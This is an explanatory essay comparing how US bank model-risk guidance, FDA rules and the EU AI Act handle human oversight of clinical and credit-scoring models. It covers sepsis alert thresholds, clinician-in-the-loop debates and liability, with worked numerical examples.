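In 2011, American bank supervisors issued guidance on model risk, known as SR 11-7, that asked banks for "effective challenge" of their models. The Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced it on 17 April 2026 with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The agencies also withdrew a 1997 bulletin on examining credit-scoring models, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

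The new guidance keeps the idea of effective challenge, which is critical analysis by objective experts who assess a model's risks and get it changed where necessary, from development through monitoring. These experts need the expertise to judge the model, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the organisation to bring about a change. For example, a hospital data scientist might have the expertise to discover that first-hour sepsis scores are unreliable but lack the standing to get the alert changed.

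Suppose a bank earns $500 on a loan that the customer repays and loses $4,500 on one that defaults. Lending is profitable if the risk of default is below 500/(500 + 4,500), or 10%. The model estimates an 8% risk for a group of applicants, so the bank expects to earn $100 per loan. An independent reviewer compares past scores with outcomes and finds that 12% of such borrowers default. The bank is therefore losing $100 per loan, and someone needs the authority to stop these loans.

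Banks have two advantages over hospitals here. They can express both kinds of error in dollars, and they eventually learn whether each loan they made was repaid, whereas in a hospital, treatment can hide whether an alert was right.

The guidance also says that developing a model is not purely technical. Business managers can question a model's assumptions, particularly when the results surprise them. It says banks should also validate models they buy, even if the seller keeps the code secret. Hospitals could apply the same rule to purchased sepsis models, though few have as many people as banks to carry it out.

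The 2026 guidance is less binding. It is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and a bank that ignores it will not face supervisory criticism for that alone. Supervisors can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. According to KPMG (2026), the guidance also excludes generative AI and AI agents, and the agencies plan to request information about them.

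The agencies cite 15 years of supervisory experience, but they do not report how many errors effective challenge has caught or what losses it has prevented. Its long use shows that large banks can organise such reviews, but is weaker evidence that the reviews work, and even weaker evidence that they would work in a hospital.

### The dispute over the clinician in the loop

In *Clinician in the loop* (BMJ, May 2026), Toro-Tobon criticises the practice of having clinicians review and approve AI output. The FDA, the EU and the World Health Organization all recommend this practice. Toro-Tobon argues that it shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors, because it relies on the fragile assumption that clinicians can care for patients while also reliably detecting and correcting the errors of complex AI systems.

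In the article's example, an endocrinologist examines a patient's thyroid with ultrasound and sees what looks like a harmless cyst, but an AI tool marks it as highly suspicious. Accepting the tool's result could lead to an unnecessary biopsy. If the endocrinologist rejects it, they have to document the reasons and reassure the patient. If the tool was right, rejecting its result delays treatment of the patient's cancer, and the endocrinologist may be liable.

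The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* summarises the legal scholar Nicholson Price's argument that central and local oversight both depend on clinicians, who often have neither the training nor the time. Central oversight, by bodies such as the FDA, leaves much of the judgement to clinicians. Local oversight, in which hospitals test AI in their own wards, takes expertise, equipment and staff that many smaller or poorer hospitals lack, so they turn to their clinicians.

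In the short term, Price wants hospitals and regulators to give clinicians clear and limited roles, with training and support. In the longer term, regulators would test whether AI systems are safe with minimal supervision by clinicians, and experts would check random samples of their output. If a system normally errs in 2% of cases, experts checking 300 cases a month would find about six errors. If the error rate tripled, they would find about 18, an increase unlikely to be due to chance. Such checks could reveal a failing system without anyone reviewing every case, but they would not protect patients whose cases were not sampled.

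Price accepts that clinicians adjust for the particular situation, and a physician at the bedside may be the only one who knows that the patient would refuse surgery. This is a good reason to ask physicians for information the system lacks, but not to ask them to judge how well the system works.

Central approval also can't cover local conditions. In one of Price's own examples, an algorithm detected pneumonia well at the hospital that developed it but failed at others because it had learned features of the original hospital's surroundings. A regulator could require tests at several hospitals but not at every one, and equipment changes after approval, so some local testing seems unavoidable. A regional service or a larger partner may have to do this testing for small hospitals.

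Central oversight is incomplete. Toro-Tobon notes that risk scores in emergency departments are often locally developed and unregulated, although the FDA regards a sepsis alarm as a device. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports that Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, wants Congress to create separate rules for models that academic medical centers build and use themselves. Duke's Sepsis Watch began as one of these models.

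The commentary from Duke and Erasmus MC in Rotterdam takes a middle position. Its authors, Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen, agree that a clinician's involvement does not by itself amount to meaningful oversight. But they would keep human judgement and build their four conditions for it (knowledge, time, authority and the ability to intervene) into every stage, from buying a system to retiring it, as Duke Health reports. The three regimes cover these conditions unevenly:

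| | FDA's Criterion 4 | EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | US bank guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Developer explains the basis to the clinician | Provider makes limits understandable; deployer chooses competent people | Experts who can assess the model |
| Time | Urgent decisions fail the test | Not named, though "support" could include it | Not named |
| Authority | Clinician makes the final decision | Deployer must grant it | Standing and influence in the bank |
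| Ability to intervene | Clinician can disregard the recommendation | Overseer can override or stop the system | Experts can get the model changed |

Only the FDA explicitly addresses time, by keeping urgent software under device regulation, but this doesn't give the physician who receives the sepsis alarm any more of it. Under the AI Act, a hospital could appoint a trained overseer with full authority but only 15 seconds for each case. An inspector could confirm the training from a certificate, but would need to test the overseer on cases with known errors to find out whether the overseer catches them.

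### Who sets the threshold

None of the three regimes specifies who must decide how many false alarms are acceptable for each case found. The FDA comes closest in an example about simple laboratory flags, where the laboratory or the clinician sets the normal range in advance. It gives no similar rule for a risk score.

Under the AI Act, a hospital must follow the supplier's instructions for use. If those fix the threshold, the supplier has in effect chosen it. If they leave it adjustable, the hospital chooses it, but the Act doesn't specify who there should do so. Under Article 25, a hospital that substantially modifies the system can take on the supplier's legal duties, which may discourage it from adapting a model to its own patients. The bank guidance refers to limits a bank sets for a model's performance, beyond which the model may need correction, not to the score at which the bank should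 refuse a loan.

Regulators have a reason not to prescribe a single threshold, since Michigan and Emory needed very different ones for the same sepsis model. But a regulator could require each hospital to record who chose its threshold, what ratio of harms the threshold implies and which local data supported it. The hospital would still make the decision, and the record would allow others to question it later.

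Hospitals can also assign responsibility themselves. *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias* (Runquist, 2026) assigns specific decisions about AI to specific leadership functions and supplies sample clauses for vendor contracts. The proposal concerns racial bias, but a hospital could assign responsibility for thresholds in the same way.

### Who is liable

The FDA's guidance and the AI Act regulate products and their use, but neither settles whether a physician must compensate a patient after following or overriding a model. In malpractice cases, American courts generally ask whether the physician acted as a reasonably competent colleague would have in the same situation. A model's output may count as evidence for either side. By definition, clinicians should not rely primarily on software that meets Criterion 4, so a physician who followed such software without thinking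 would probably find it hard to blame the developer.

Fear of liability can change the threshold for a biopsy without anyone deciding to change it. Suppose the endocrinologist, having considered the AI tool's warning, puts the risk of cancer at 2%. If missing a cancer is 19 times as bad for the patient as an unnecessary biopsy, a biopsy is worthwhile only when the risk is above 5%, so this patient should not have one. But the endocrinologist also fears having to explain in court why they overrode the tool. If that fear makes a missed cancer feel 99 times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, their threshold falls to 1% and the patient gets the biopsy. For 1,000 such patients, this means 980 unnecessary biopsies (980 units of harm) to avoid 20 missed cancers (380 units).

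The numbers are invented, and physicians may also fear claims over unnecessary procedures. But overriding the tool leaves a written record of disagreement, which following it usually doesn't, so physicians will probably feel more pressure to follow warnings than to override them. When the tool's output is wrongly reassuring, the same pressure could lead a physician to do too little.

In the EU, the Product Liability Directive of 2024 treats software as a product, so an injured patient can claim against the manufacturer if the software was defective. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law. One case of sepsis after a score of 15% doesn't prove a defect, because such cases also occur with a well-calibrated model. To show that the score was too low for patients like this one, a claimant would need records from many patients and a model expert to analyse them.

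Clinicians would like clearer rules. *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan* (Abu Assab, Al Bahar and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 22 health professionals and concludes that institutions need policies on how staff use, document, challenge and override AI output. A hospital could adopt a written rule that physicians need not order a biopsy below an agreed risk, and that one sentence of explanation is enough for an override. The rule would not bind a court, but a physician who followed it could point to a policy set by people who had seen the model's local results. The hospital would also have to answer for the policy.
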